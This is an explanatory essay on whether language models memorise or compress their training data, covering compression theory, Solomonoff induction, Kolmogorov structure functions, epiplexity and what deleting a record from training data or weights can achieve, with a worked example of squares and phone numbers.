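# Whether trained predictors memorise or compress their training data, and what can be removed from their weights

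## What it means to memorise or compress training data

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. The best-known predictors are large language models, which predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains such a model on trillions of words, and the result is a file of numbers far smaller than the training text. Researchers disagree about what those numbers store. They might store individual records, such as a phone number or a verse of a song, or only the patterns behind such records, such as grammar, arithmetic and the usual form of a news report. They might also store both, in which case the proportion matters.

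Whether a model memorises or compresses its training data affects what can be removed from it. Suppose a person asks a company to take their phone number out of a trained model. If the model stores the number as a separate item, an engineer can try to find and erase it. But if a fact can be inferred from everything else the model learned, erasing the document that stated it will achieve little. Such a request is plausible, since *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) lists several earlier studies that recovered sensitive data such as phone numbers and usernames from language models.

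Courts now face the same question in copyright cases, and they have split. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court counted both memorising song lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user as reproduction. In a later case against the music generator Suno, the same court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards detail but keeps the original recognisable, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). But the High Court in London held in 2025 that an image model made by Stability AI was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures, a ruling cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). Getty has since appealed,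 as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### Tokens, weights and loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses them to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next, given the tokens so far.

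In pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the network's weights slightly so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as sample conversations. Both stages usually minimise the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The loss would be zero if the network gave every actual next token a probability of 1.

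### Why prediction and compression are one task

With base-2 logarithms, that loss is also the number of bits per token that a computer needs to store the text with the model's help. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) sets out this connection, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. A symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

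Arithmetic coding achieves these code lengths by turning a whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one slice for each possible first symbol, each as wide as that symbol's probability. It keeps the slice of the symbol that actually occurs, divides that slice in the same way for the second symbol, and repeats this until the message ends. It then writes enough binary digits to identify a number inside the final slice. Delétang and colleagues work through the string "AIXI". Their model gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. After A, the letter I has a probability of 0.6, and the interval shrinks to 0.09–0.36. After the last two letters, the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to encode the string. A decoder with the same model recovers the string by finding which slice contains the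 number, reading off that slice's letter, and dividing the slice again.

The width of the last slice is the product of the symbols' probabilities. Specifying a point in a slice of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each symbol of probability p adds −log₂ p bits. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message.

Take the line "Paris is the capital of France", with probabilities invented for the purpose:

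| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1/4,096 | 12.00 |
| is | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| the | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| capital | 1/8 | 3.00 |
| of | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| France | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The model's code for the line is 20.2 bits long. A plain text file uses 8 bits for each of the 30 characters, or 240 in total. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would need 15.6 bits per token, or about 94 for the line's six tokens. Most of the bits in the table go to "Paris", because almost anything can start a sentence, while "France" takes almost none once the rest of the line is known. The model's next-token loss on the line is 20.2 bits divided by six tokens, or 3.4 bits per token. Any change to the weights that lowers this loss shortens the code by the same amount per token, which is why Delétang and colleagues say that current training methods "use a maximum-compression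 objective".

Conversely, any compressor defines a predictor. If a possible continuation would add n bits to the compressed data, the predictor gives it a probability of 2^-n. Delétang and colleagues used this method to turn gzip, an ordinary file compressor, into a crude generator.

Low loss on the training text doesn't show whether a network has compressed the text or only stored it. A decoder needs the model as well as the code, so the count of bits has to include both. If a network's weights contained its whole training text word for word, it would give every true token a probability near 1, and the code for that text would shrink to almost nothing, but the bits would only have moved from the code into the weights. To tell storage from real compression, we have to ask what kind of information the text contains.

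### Squares and phone numbers

A small file can illustrate the difference between memorising and compressing. It lists the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, one per line, followed by 100 random ten-digit phone numbers.

Written out, the squares take 6,543 characters, or some 52,000 bits. A program of 33 characters in the programming language Python prints all of them:

`for n in range(1,1001):print(n*n)`

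The program that prints the squares takes 264 bits. If the list ran to the square of a million, the program would be three characters longer. The squares share a regularity, which is any pattern that lets data fit into fewer bits than a plain listing takes. In this case, the regularity determines every number in the list.

The only regularity in the phone numbers is that each line consists of ten digits. A compressor can use this because a text file uses 8 bits for each digit, while a digit needs only about 3.3. Ten random digits can form ten billion different numbers, and log₂ of ten billion is about 33.2, so each number needs about 33.2 bits and the 100 need about 3,320. (Real phone numbers share area codes and would need somewhat less.) A compressor is very unlikely to do better, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists of numbers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026),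 in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard counting argument, which shows that the chance that some program shortens a random string by c bits or more is below 2⁻ᶜ. The chance of saving even 20 of the 3,320 bits is therefore less than one in a million.

Trained networks cannot compress random data either. When Delétang and colleagues tested compressors on random data, gzip left it at 100.0% of its original size, and Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters, expanded it to 103.2%. The same model compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to 8.9% of its original size, not counting the size of the model itself.

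If a network trained on the file predicts the phone numbers well, its weights must hold information about those particular numbers, because it could not have come from anywhere else. Memorisation is the information a model's weights hold about particular training records, beyond what they hold about the source of those records. If the network learns the rule for squares, it can also continue the list with 1,002,001, the square of 1,001, which was never in the file. Generalisation is information about the source of the data that also helps the model predict records outside its training data. The network could instead memorise the squares as a thousand separate entries, but then it could not produce the square of 1,001. The loss on the file alone would not show whether the network had learned the rule or memorised the entries.

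The file also shows why some deletions fail. Anyone who sees the other 999 squares can restore a deleted line for the square of 437 as 190,969. That line is derivable information, meaning that it can be worked out from the rest of the training data. A deleted phone number is independent information, because nobody could recover it from the other 99. Much of the text on the internet lies between these extremes, but clear cases of independent information are fairly common. Finzi and colleagues cite configuration files full of randomly generated API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, as data with almost nothing to learn.

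### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on x. If programs may also read a second string y, a much shorter one may be enough to print x. The fewest bits such a program needs is the conditional complexity K(x | y), which makes the distinction between the two kinds of information more precise. Given the rest of the file, the conditional complexity of the square of 437 is tiny, while that of a phone number is still about 33 bits, the same as without the file.

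No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short search program could use it to check strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But the search program is only a few thousand bits long, so the string it prints has a complexity of at most a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers use upper bounds. Any compressor gives one, and the code length under a good language model is often the best available for text. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that averages over all programs and gives shorter ones more weight, can't be computed either, but mathematicians can prove theorems about it.

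### How researchers define memorisation

Researchers measure memorisation in three main ways. Zhang and colleagues define the memorisation of a document as how much more accurate models are on it, on average, when they trained with it than when they trained without it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure it in bits, as how much shorter a record's shortest description becomes when someone who already knows the source of the data also has the trained model. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, claim memorisation only when the model generates a training passage with a probability too high for ordinary predictability to explain.

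All three approaches count a phone number that occurs once in the training data as memorised if the model has learned it. A model trained without that record would not know the number. If the model gives the full number a probability of 1/2, the number's code length falls from 33.2 bits to 1, so the model holds 32.2 bits about it. A prompt will also produce the number far more often than chance would. The approaches disagree when the same number appears in fifty documents. Leaving out one copy then changes almost nothing, so Zhang and colleagues' score drops towards zero. They intend this, because they want to separate rare details from common knowledge. The other two approaches still count the number as memorised, which is more useful to someone who wants it removed.

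Facts that a model can derive cause a different problem, mostly for tests of output. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training document that states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number. A model that outputs the right value may have stored it or calculated it. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, in effect subtracting what general ability would produce anyway. Tests of output are still the most common, because measuring the effect of leaving records out requires training many models, which *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) calls prohibitive for large models.

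### Store, compress, or both

One position is that trained networks mainly store their training data. The Munich court's comparison with JPEG and MP3 files leans towards this view, but the court only had to find a handful of songs in the model, and a model can contain those while nearly all of its weights serve some other purpose. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that reconstructing training data does not necessarily show whether a copy exists inside the model.

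Others hold that networks mainly compress. The training objective rewards short codes, and learning a rule that helps on millions of documents saves far more bits than memorising any single record. The weights are also too small to hold a complete copy of the training data. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes. The text is some 200 times larger than the weights, and no known method compresses ordinary text that far without loss. The weights still have plenty of room for particular passages, since 32 gigabytes is the size of a large library of books in plain text.

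Morris and colleagues take a third view, that networks do both, in proportions set by the amount of data and the size of the network. In their experiments, networks memorised data until they reached a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, and relied increasingly on general patterns when the data exceeded that capacity. For the file of squares and phone numbers, this predicts that a large enough network, given enough passes over the file, will store both the rule and the 3,320 bits, while a very small one will do best by keeping the rule and losing most of the phone numbers. An engineer who wanted to remove a phone number would then have something to remove from the large network and perhaps nothing to remove from the small one. Both networks could still produce the square of 437 as long as they kept the rule.

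## What Solomonoff's ideal predictor learns from data

A network with few weights cannot retain all its training data, and a larger one can retain more. To separate the effects of the data from those of the network, theorists study a predictor with unlimited memory and computing time. Solomonoff (1964) proposed one in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*. It assigns every sequence a probability before any data arrive, based on the lengths of the programs that print the sequence on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Solomonoff proved little about it at the time. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous around 1970, as Sterkenburg (2026) recounts in *Solomonoff induction*.

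### A weighted vote of programs

The machine reads its program from a tape one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. Let x be the data so far, written in bits. Now take every program whose output begins with x, whatever it prints afterwards. The definition admits only programs that would fail to print x if they lost their last bit, because otherwise the same program would count many times over with useless bits added at the end. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), and the universal probability of x is the sum of these weights:

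M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all such programs p

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the weights with coin flips. If someone writes a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular ten-bit program is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. M(x) is therefore the chance that a machine running a program written this way prints something that begins with x.

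The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs printing a 1 next. Suppose only three programs are left, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. The shortest prints a 1 next and the other two print a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1, so the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If a 0 appears, the ten-bit program is permanently eliminated. Li and Vitányi describe inductive reasoning as re-assigning a probability to a law, which this predictor does entirely by eliminating programs.

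The list of squares shows how a rule comes to outweigh a literal list in such a vote. If we assume for simplicity that the machine runs Python directly, the rule takes about 264 bits. A second program could store the squares seen so far as a literal list and then print zeros. This program may well be shorter at first, but the first 31 squares contain 81 digits, or 269 bits at 3.3 bits per digit, and from then on it is longer than the rule. Each six-digit square adds another 20 bits to it, which divides its weight by about a million, while the rule stays the same length.

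Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next add up to slightly less than 1. Solomonoff also defined a normalised version, which divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x). The difference rarely matters, but one exception comes up below.

### How much it loses to the true source

Most data involve chance, so it helps to describe their source as a probability distribution μ, where μ(x) is the probability that the source's output begins with x. The source is computable if some program calculates these probabilities, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that does. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M can also be written, up to a constant factor, as a weighted sum over all computable sources ν (and some that may stop without warning):

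M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

The main guarantee follows in two steps. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the one term that belongs to the true source:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into code lengths:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The ideal predictor therefore needs at most about K(μ) bits more in total than someone who knew the true source from the start, however long the data become. The source of the example file produces the thousand squares and then lines of ten random digits. Suppose a 600-bit program describes it. Someone who knew the source would need 3,320 bits to encode the 100 phone numbers, and the ideal predictor would need at most about 3,920 for the whole file. With a million phone numbers, someone who knew the source would need 33 million bits, and the ideal predictor would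 still need at most about 600 more.

The two steps don't require μ to be the true source. Sterkenburg's version of the proof compares the ideal predictor with any computable predictor on any sequence, and a trained language model is a computable predictor. But for such a model the bound is weak in practice. A model with 32 gigabytes of weights may take up to 256 billion bits to describe, so the theorem allows the ideal predictor to fall that many bits behind it, which makes the bound useless for a single book.

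For data without randomness, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. If a program of N bits prints the sequence, μ(x) is 1 and the total code length is at most about N bits. Each time the predictor assigns the wrong bit more than half the probability, the right bit adds more than one bit to the code length, so this can happen fewer than N times. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the same limit for an endless data stream from an N-bit program. On an endless list of squares, the ideal predictor would guess fewer than about 264 bits wrong before it stopped making mistakes.

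With a random source, even the best predictor guesses wrong, so theorists measure how far the ideal's probabilities lie from the true ones. At each step, the expected number of extra bits, multiplied by ln 2, is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 0. Adding this up over all steps gives the bound that *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls Solomonoff's central result:

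expected sum of (M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant

If K(μ) is 600 bits, the right-hand side is about 208, ignoring the constant. A prediction that differs from the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average at most 20,800 predictions can be that far off, even in an endless file.

The bounds limit the total error but don't determine when the errors occur. After n ones in a row, the probability that M gives to a 0 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), and K(n) is small when n is easy to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter point out an odd consequence, that a 0 is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. The total bound may also be uninformative for short data, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents it as a justification for Solomonoff prediction on long sequences of low complexity.

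### Which regularities it finds

Theorists often say that Solomonoff induction finds all regularities in its data, meaning every regularity that a program can compute, including ones that no person would notice. Rathmanner and Hutter's example is a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π. A list of phone numbers that a computer generated from a short seed would also count. Gzip could not detect the pattern in the list's digits, but a short program can print them all, so the ideal predictor would eventually predict them correctly.

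The guarantee assumes that a computable source produced the whole sequence. Uniformly random digits meet this condition, since a program can calculate that each has a probability of 1/10. Real phone numbers come from telephone companies and their customers, and nobody can be sure that any computable distribution describes them. It is therefore unclear whether such records could spoil the prediction of the squares next to them.

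*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies a simple case of this, a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. It proves that the normalised predictor's probability for the repeated bits approaches 1. The same holds for any computable pattern inside otherwise patternless data. The unnormalised version can fail on the repeated bits, the exception mentioned above.

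The learning can be slow, however. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that the errors on the repeated bits can add up to infinity even though they tend to zero. Their upper bounds for general patterns also grow exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, whereas the classical bound grows only in proportion to it. No program can print a sequence on which the sum diverges, and a computable random source produces one with probability zero, so ordinary random phone numbers wouldn't cause the problem. For the ordinary predictor, it is still unknown whether the result of Lattimore and colleagues extends to patterns that fix only the probabilities of certain bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) shows that it does for a variant with access to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions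 no program can.

The choice of machine also matters. Like the choice of programming language, it changes K by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg warns that this constant can be arbitrarily large. An engineer could design a universal machine that prints a certain phone number whenever its program starts with a 1. On that machine, M would give the number a probability of at least 1/2 before seeing any data. The long-run guarantees would still hold, but with a larger constant.

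Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains the ideal predictor's success. The proof works for any positive weights, since the extra code length for a source with weight w is at most −log₂ w. Rathmanner and Hutter, by contrast, regard the definition as a justification of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Sterkenburg seems right that any positive weights would secure eventual success, but the weights affect how soon it comes. With weights of 2^(−K), the predictor succeeds soonest on sources with short descriptions, which helps if real sources tend to have them.

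### Two-part codes and the structure function

M combines regular and random information in a single number. A two-part code separates them by first describing a model and then identifying the data among everything the model allows. The minimum description length principle in statistics selects the model that minimises the total length of the two parts. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, use finite sets as models. Describing a set S that contains the string x takes K(S) bits, and giving the position of x in a list of the members of S takes another log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members.

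Four possible models of the example file illustrate the trade-off. The lengths of the first two are assumptions, and the other figures follow from them.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 7,643 digits and line breaks | 100 | 26,440 | 26,540 |
| The squares, then any 100 phone numbers | 600 | 3,320 | 3,920 |
| The squares, 50 given phone numbers, then any 50 | 2,260 | 1,660 | 3,920 |
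| This exact file | 3,920 | 0 | 3,920 |

Adding the rule for squares makes the model 500 bits longer but shortens the second part by more than 23,000 bits. Adding a phone number lengthens the model and shortens the second part by the same 33.2 bits, so the total stays constant from the second row on.

Kolmogorov proposed in 1974 to study this trade for individual strings. His structure function asks how small a set containing x can be if its description may take at most α bits:

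h_x(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

As α grows, h_x(α) falls. The sum α + h_x(α) can't drop more than a constant below K(x), because the two parts together describe x. The model with the shortest description for which the sum reaches K(x) is the minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat the length of that description as the amount of meaningful information in x and the rest of K(x) as noise. Other theorists call this length the sophistication of x. In the example, the sophistication is about 600 bits, and the noise is the 3,320 bits of phone numbers. A long string of coin flips has a high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, since "any string of this length" is a sufficient model.

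A model shorter than the minimal sufficient statistic misses some of the data's structure, while a longer one uses its extra bits to store noise, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi identify with overfitting. They also proved that the shortest two-part code under a limit on model size always yields a model that fits the data about as well as that limit allows. A model fits well when no simple property distinguishes the data from most other members of the set it describes. By this standard, a fair coin is a bad model for 100,000 zeros in a row, even if one produced them.

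The split isn't always this clean. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that the structure function can take almost any shape that falls steadily enough, so for some strings no simple model is sufficient. The example was built so that the squares and phone numbers would separate easily, and ordinary text is unlikely to separate as well.

A predictor that kept only the 600-bit model could still produce a convincing file, with the right squares and 100 invented phone numbers. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe the same effect with a picture of rain. A sender with little capacity can tell the receiver that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random.

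### Why the ideal predictor needn't choose

The ideal predictor bases each prediction on the whole history x, so it keeps every record and also finds every computable pattern in them. If the file continued with a line that repeats an earlier phone number, programs that copy from the list would have most of the weight in the prediction after a few digits, because pointing to one of 100 entries takes only about 7 bits, plus the instruction to copy, while a new number takes 33.2 bits. If the file continued with more squares, the predictor would use the rule for squares to predict them.

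Whether the ideal predictor has "memorised" the 100 phone numbers depends on how one writes M. In the version with programs, every surviving program has printed the numbers, so each must contain them in some form. In the version with sources, most of the weight goes to a source that produces random digits and contains none of the phone numbers. The two versions give the same probabilities up to a constant factor, just as the last three rows of the table give the same total, so memorising and compressing describe the same calculation for the ideal predictor.

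Training a network requires a choice between memorising and compressing the data, because the weights hold a limited number of bits and the network can't access the training file afterwards. It then computes its predictions from only its weights and the current prompt.

Storing a phone number saves no bits in total, as the table shows, but it lowers the network's next-token loss on the file by 33.2 bits, because the loss leaves out the size of the model. Training therefore pushes a network to store noise for as long as it has room. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a network with room for 2,000 bits would have about 560 weights. The best use of that room would be to store the 600-bit model first, because the rule for squares saves far more bits than it takes up, and then 42 of the phone numbers. The network would lose the other 58, while the ideal predictor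 would still have all 100. A real network of that size would probably never learn to square numbers.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs to bring them closer to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but their networks also had a fixed number of weights.

### What the ideal predictor recovers after a deletion

Suppose someone deletes the line for the square of 437 from the file and has the ideal predictor fill it in. The rule for squares still gives the answer. A program that puts a misprint in the missing line would also fit the remaining data, but it needs extra bits to specify the misprint. If it needs 20 extra bits, it has about a millionth of the weight of the program without the misprint. The predictor therefore restores the line with near certainty.

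If a deleted phone number's ten digits were random, however, and nothing else in the file depends on them, the ideal predictor can only guess them, with a one in ten billion chance of being right. M gives slightly more weight to numbers with short descriptions, such as ten zeros, but that doesn't help on average, and neither does more computing power.

Derivable information can be hard to spot, though. If the phone numbers were listed in ascending order, the missing number's neighbours would typically narrow it to a range of 200 million, which improves the odds of guessing it about fiftyfold. If another document gave the sum of all 100 numbers, anyone could recover the missing one exactly by subtraction. And if the same number appeared in an email signature elsewhere in the data, the predictor could copy it. To remove the number, an engineer has to remove these traces as well as the record.

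Deleting the number from the ideal predictor's history removes it completely, because the predictor stores information nowhere else. Deleting it from a network's training file after training doesn't change the weights. Removing it from the weights is a separate task, and at best it leaves the network with the same one-in-ten-billion chance of guessing the number as the ideal predictor. Removing the square of 437 is harder in a different way, because the network would have to lose the rule for squaring numbers, or keep it and learn an exception for 437.

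### How much a few observations can reveal

Some writers on artificial intelligence make a much stronger claim about ideal reasoners. One work of fiction suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. If that were right, deleting almost any facts might be pointless, because a powerful enough reasoner could work them out again from very little data.

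Solomonoff's bounds give the claim some support. The basic laws of physics may well fit into far fewer bits than the millions that a single photograph can contain. The bounds do not imply that learning a law must take the centuries of observation that physicists needed.

But the bounds concern prediction, and the relative weight of two programs changes only when they assign different probabilities to the data. The computational physicist and blogger titotal argues that a short video of a falling apple fits Newton's gravity, general relativity and a plain rule that things accelerate downwards. Newton's gravity also predicts that apples attract each other, but the force between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze exerts about 0.02 newtons on an apple, roughly ten billion times as much. To distinguish Newton's gravity from general relativity, physicists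 needed the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the sun. More frames of the same fall hardly help, because after the first few they are almost entirely predictable.

The ideal predictor would have general relativity "under consideration" in the trivial sense that it gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight before the first frame arrives. If relativity takes 500 bits more than the plain rule, it starts with 2^(−500) times the weight, and a video on which the two agree does not change that ratio. Relativity might be the simpler theory when written in the right mathematics. That would change the odds, but because of the choice of machine rather than anything in the video of the apple.

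titotal's own example is a good warning against reading too much into pictures. The post shows an apple and a field of grass and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could get from them to relativity. Both images turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The shortest account of those pixels may involve no gravity at all.

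Under any theory of physics, n bits of data can carry at most n bits of information about anything else, and usually carry far less. The strong claim is therefore partly right about deletion. An ideal reasoner could work out the law of gravity from tables of planetary positions, so removing every page that states the law would achieve little if the tables stayed in the data. A video of an apple might not be enough to work out the law, and neither the tables nor the video would allow the reasoner to recover a random phone number that had been deleted.

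## Whether limits on computation change the ideal result

Solomonoff's guarantees hold for a predictor that can run every program for an unlimited time. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, and no predictor that runs on a real computer can match those guarantees in full. For any computable predictor, someone can construct a sequence that it predicts badly by calculating its probabilities for the next bit at each step and writing down the less likely bit. Encoding the sequence with the predictor's probabilities then takes at least one bit of code for every bit of the sequence. But a program only slightly longer than the predictor can print the whole sequence, so the ideal predictor would make a limited number of mistakes on it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) cites a thesis by Sterkenburg for the broader conclusion that no computable approximation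 can have any of the ideal predictor's optimality properties.

Such sequences are artificial, though, and generating one takes longer than running the predictor that fails on it. A time-limited predictor might still do nearly as well as any predictor with a somewhat tighter time limit. We then need a measure of how much such a predictor can learn from its data.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

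Finzi and colleagues use a two-part code, like the ones in Kolmogorov's structure function, but they admit only models that run fast enough. Let X be a random string of n bits from some source, and let T(n) be a limit on the number of computing steps. A program P qualifies if, within that limit, it can calculate the probability P(x) of any n-bit string x and can also draw random samples with those probabilities. Among the programs that qualify, P* is the one that minimises

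|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E stands for the average over all the strings the source might produce. The second term is therefore the expected code length of the data. The two parts of the minimum are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is a time-limited version of sophistication. It measures the structure that a predictor can learn within a given time limit, while time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that predictor. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has almost none of either.

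For the file of squares and random phone numbers, a time limit hardly changes the split between structure and noise, because squaring takes almost no time. But the definition of epiplexity does break the tie between models that store some of the phone numbers and models that store none, in favour of those that store none. It averages over every file the source could have produced, and a program that stores particular numbers is longer and fails on nearly all the other files. Epiplexity therefore counts only what generalises, which excludes memorised numbers.

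Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training networks. Their simpler method estimates how much structure a network has learned from the area between its training loss curve and the final loss. A network that keeps improving for a long time has learned a lot of structure, while one that stops improving early, or never improves, has learned little. A stricter method counts the bits needed to rebuild the trained network by training a copy on synthetic data. It usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two methods rank datasets similarly.

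With the stricter method and networks of up to 160 million parameters, web text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, which had more than small images. In all three, this structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information, and more than 99% of the information in the images looked random. So once a network has learned all the structure it can, it can lower its training loss much further only by memorising.

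### Patterns that no efficient predictor can find

If a computer generated a list of phone numbers from a short seed, the ideal predictor would eventually learn to predict them. A time-limited predictor probably never would, if the computer used a good pseudorandom generator. Such a generator is a fast program G that stretches a seed of k random bits into a much longer string of n bits, which no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The probability that such a test passes the generator's string can differ from the probability that it passes a truly random one by at most ε(k), which must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², or any other fixed power of 1/k as k grows. The machine-learning library Jax, for instance, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and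 so on, with the seed as the key.

Finzi and colleagues prove two bounds for the output of such a generator, where c is a constant:

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly ≤ n + c

S_Poly ≤ c + nε(k)

To an efficient predictor, the string therefore contains almost n bits of randomness and almost no structure, even though its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about k bits plus the length of the generator.

The bounds follow from using a predictor as a test. Given an efficient program P, anyone can calculate a string's code length under P and check whether it is at least b bits shorter than n. Because the probabilities of all strings add up to 1, at most 2^(n−b) of the 2^n strings can have codes that short. A truly random string therefore passes with probability at most 2^(−b), and a string from the generator with probability at most 2^(−b) + ε(k). For a saving of 20 bits, this is at most about one in a million,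 plus ε(k). Adding up these probabilities over all possible savings from 0 to n bits gives an average saving of less than 2 + nε(k), which gives the lower bound on the entropy. The other bounds come from a trivial program that gives every string the same probability. Because this program exists, the two parts of the best code total at most about n bits plus a constant. The entropy takes up nearly all of that, which leaves almost nothing for epiplexity.

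Suppose a telephone company generates a million ten-digit numbers using a 5,000-bit program and a 256-bit seed. The ideal predictor needs at most about 5,300 bits for the list, while an efficient predictor needs about 33 million bits. Trying every possible seed at a billion billion per second would take more than 10^51 years.

All this assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. If the assumption is right, no efficient learner can find every regularity in its data, whatever its design and however much data it has. The theorem doesn't show how common such hidden regularities are. Web pages contain some encrypted text and scrambled identifiers, but grammar and arithmetic are clearly learnable.

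The theorem also affects which information can be removed. If someone deletes one of the company's million numbers, the ideal predictor can recover the seed from the others and restore it. For every efficient predictor, the number is effectively independent of the others, so deleting it works in practice unless the seed and the program appear elsewhere in the data.

The order of the data matters for a similar reason. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, any computer can predict the product. If the product comes first, the primes are very hard to predict, even though the product determines them. The total information is essentially the same in both orders under Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy can differ between the two orders, again assuming that suitable one-way functions exist.

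### Structure that the rules never mention

A time limit can also make a predictor learn more than the ideal predictor needs to. Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules only determine whether each cell is alive, but patterns that behave like moving objects soon appear. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

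A predictor with enough time can work out the board a thousand steps ahead by applying the rules a thousand times, which takes a very short program. One with less time has to take shortcuts, such as learning to recognise gliders and other common patterns and knowing how fast each one moves and what happens when they collide. A program that does this is much longer, so the same data have a higher epiplexity for the predictor with less time.

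Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence that compares two predictors, one with much less time than the other. To predict a single step of the rules, the two need amounts of structure that differ by at most a constant. To predict many steps, the predictor with less time needs more structure, and the gap grows without limit as the board gets larger. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult.

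The evidence comes from language models trained on a simpler system, a row of 64 cells in which each cell changes at every step according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict it perfectly, and the measured epiplexity was low. Rule 30 produced rows that looked random, and the models learned nothing. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating program is a poor guide to how much a limited learner can learn from its output.

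In another experiment with rule 54, one network predicted the final row directly, while another worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose with more computation. Above a certain amount, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. Finzi and colleagues infer from this drop in description length that it had probably learned the rule itself. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computation should usually reveal more structure.

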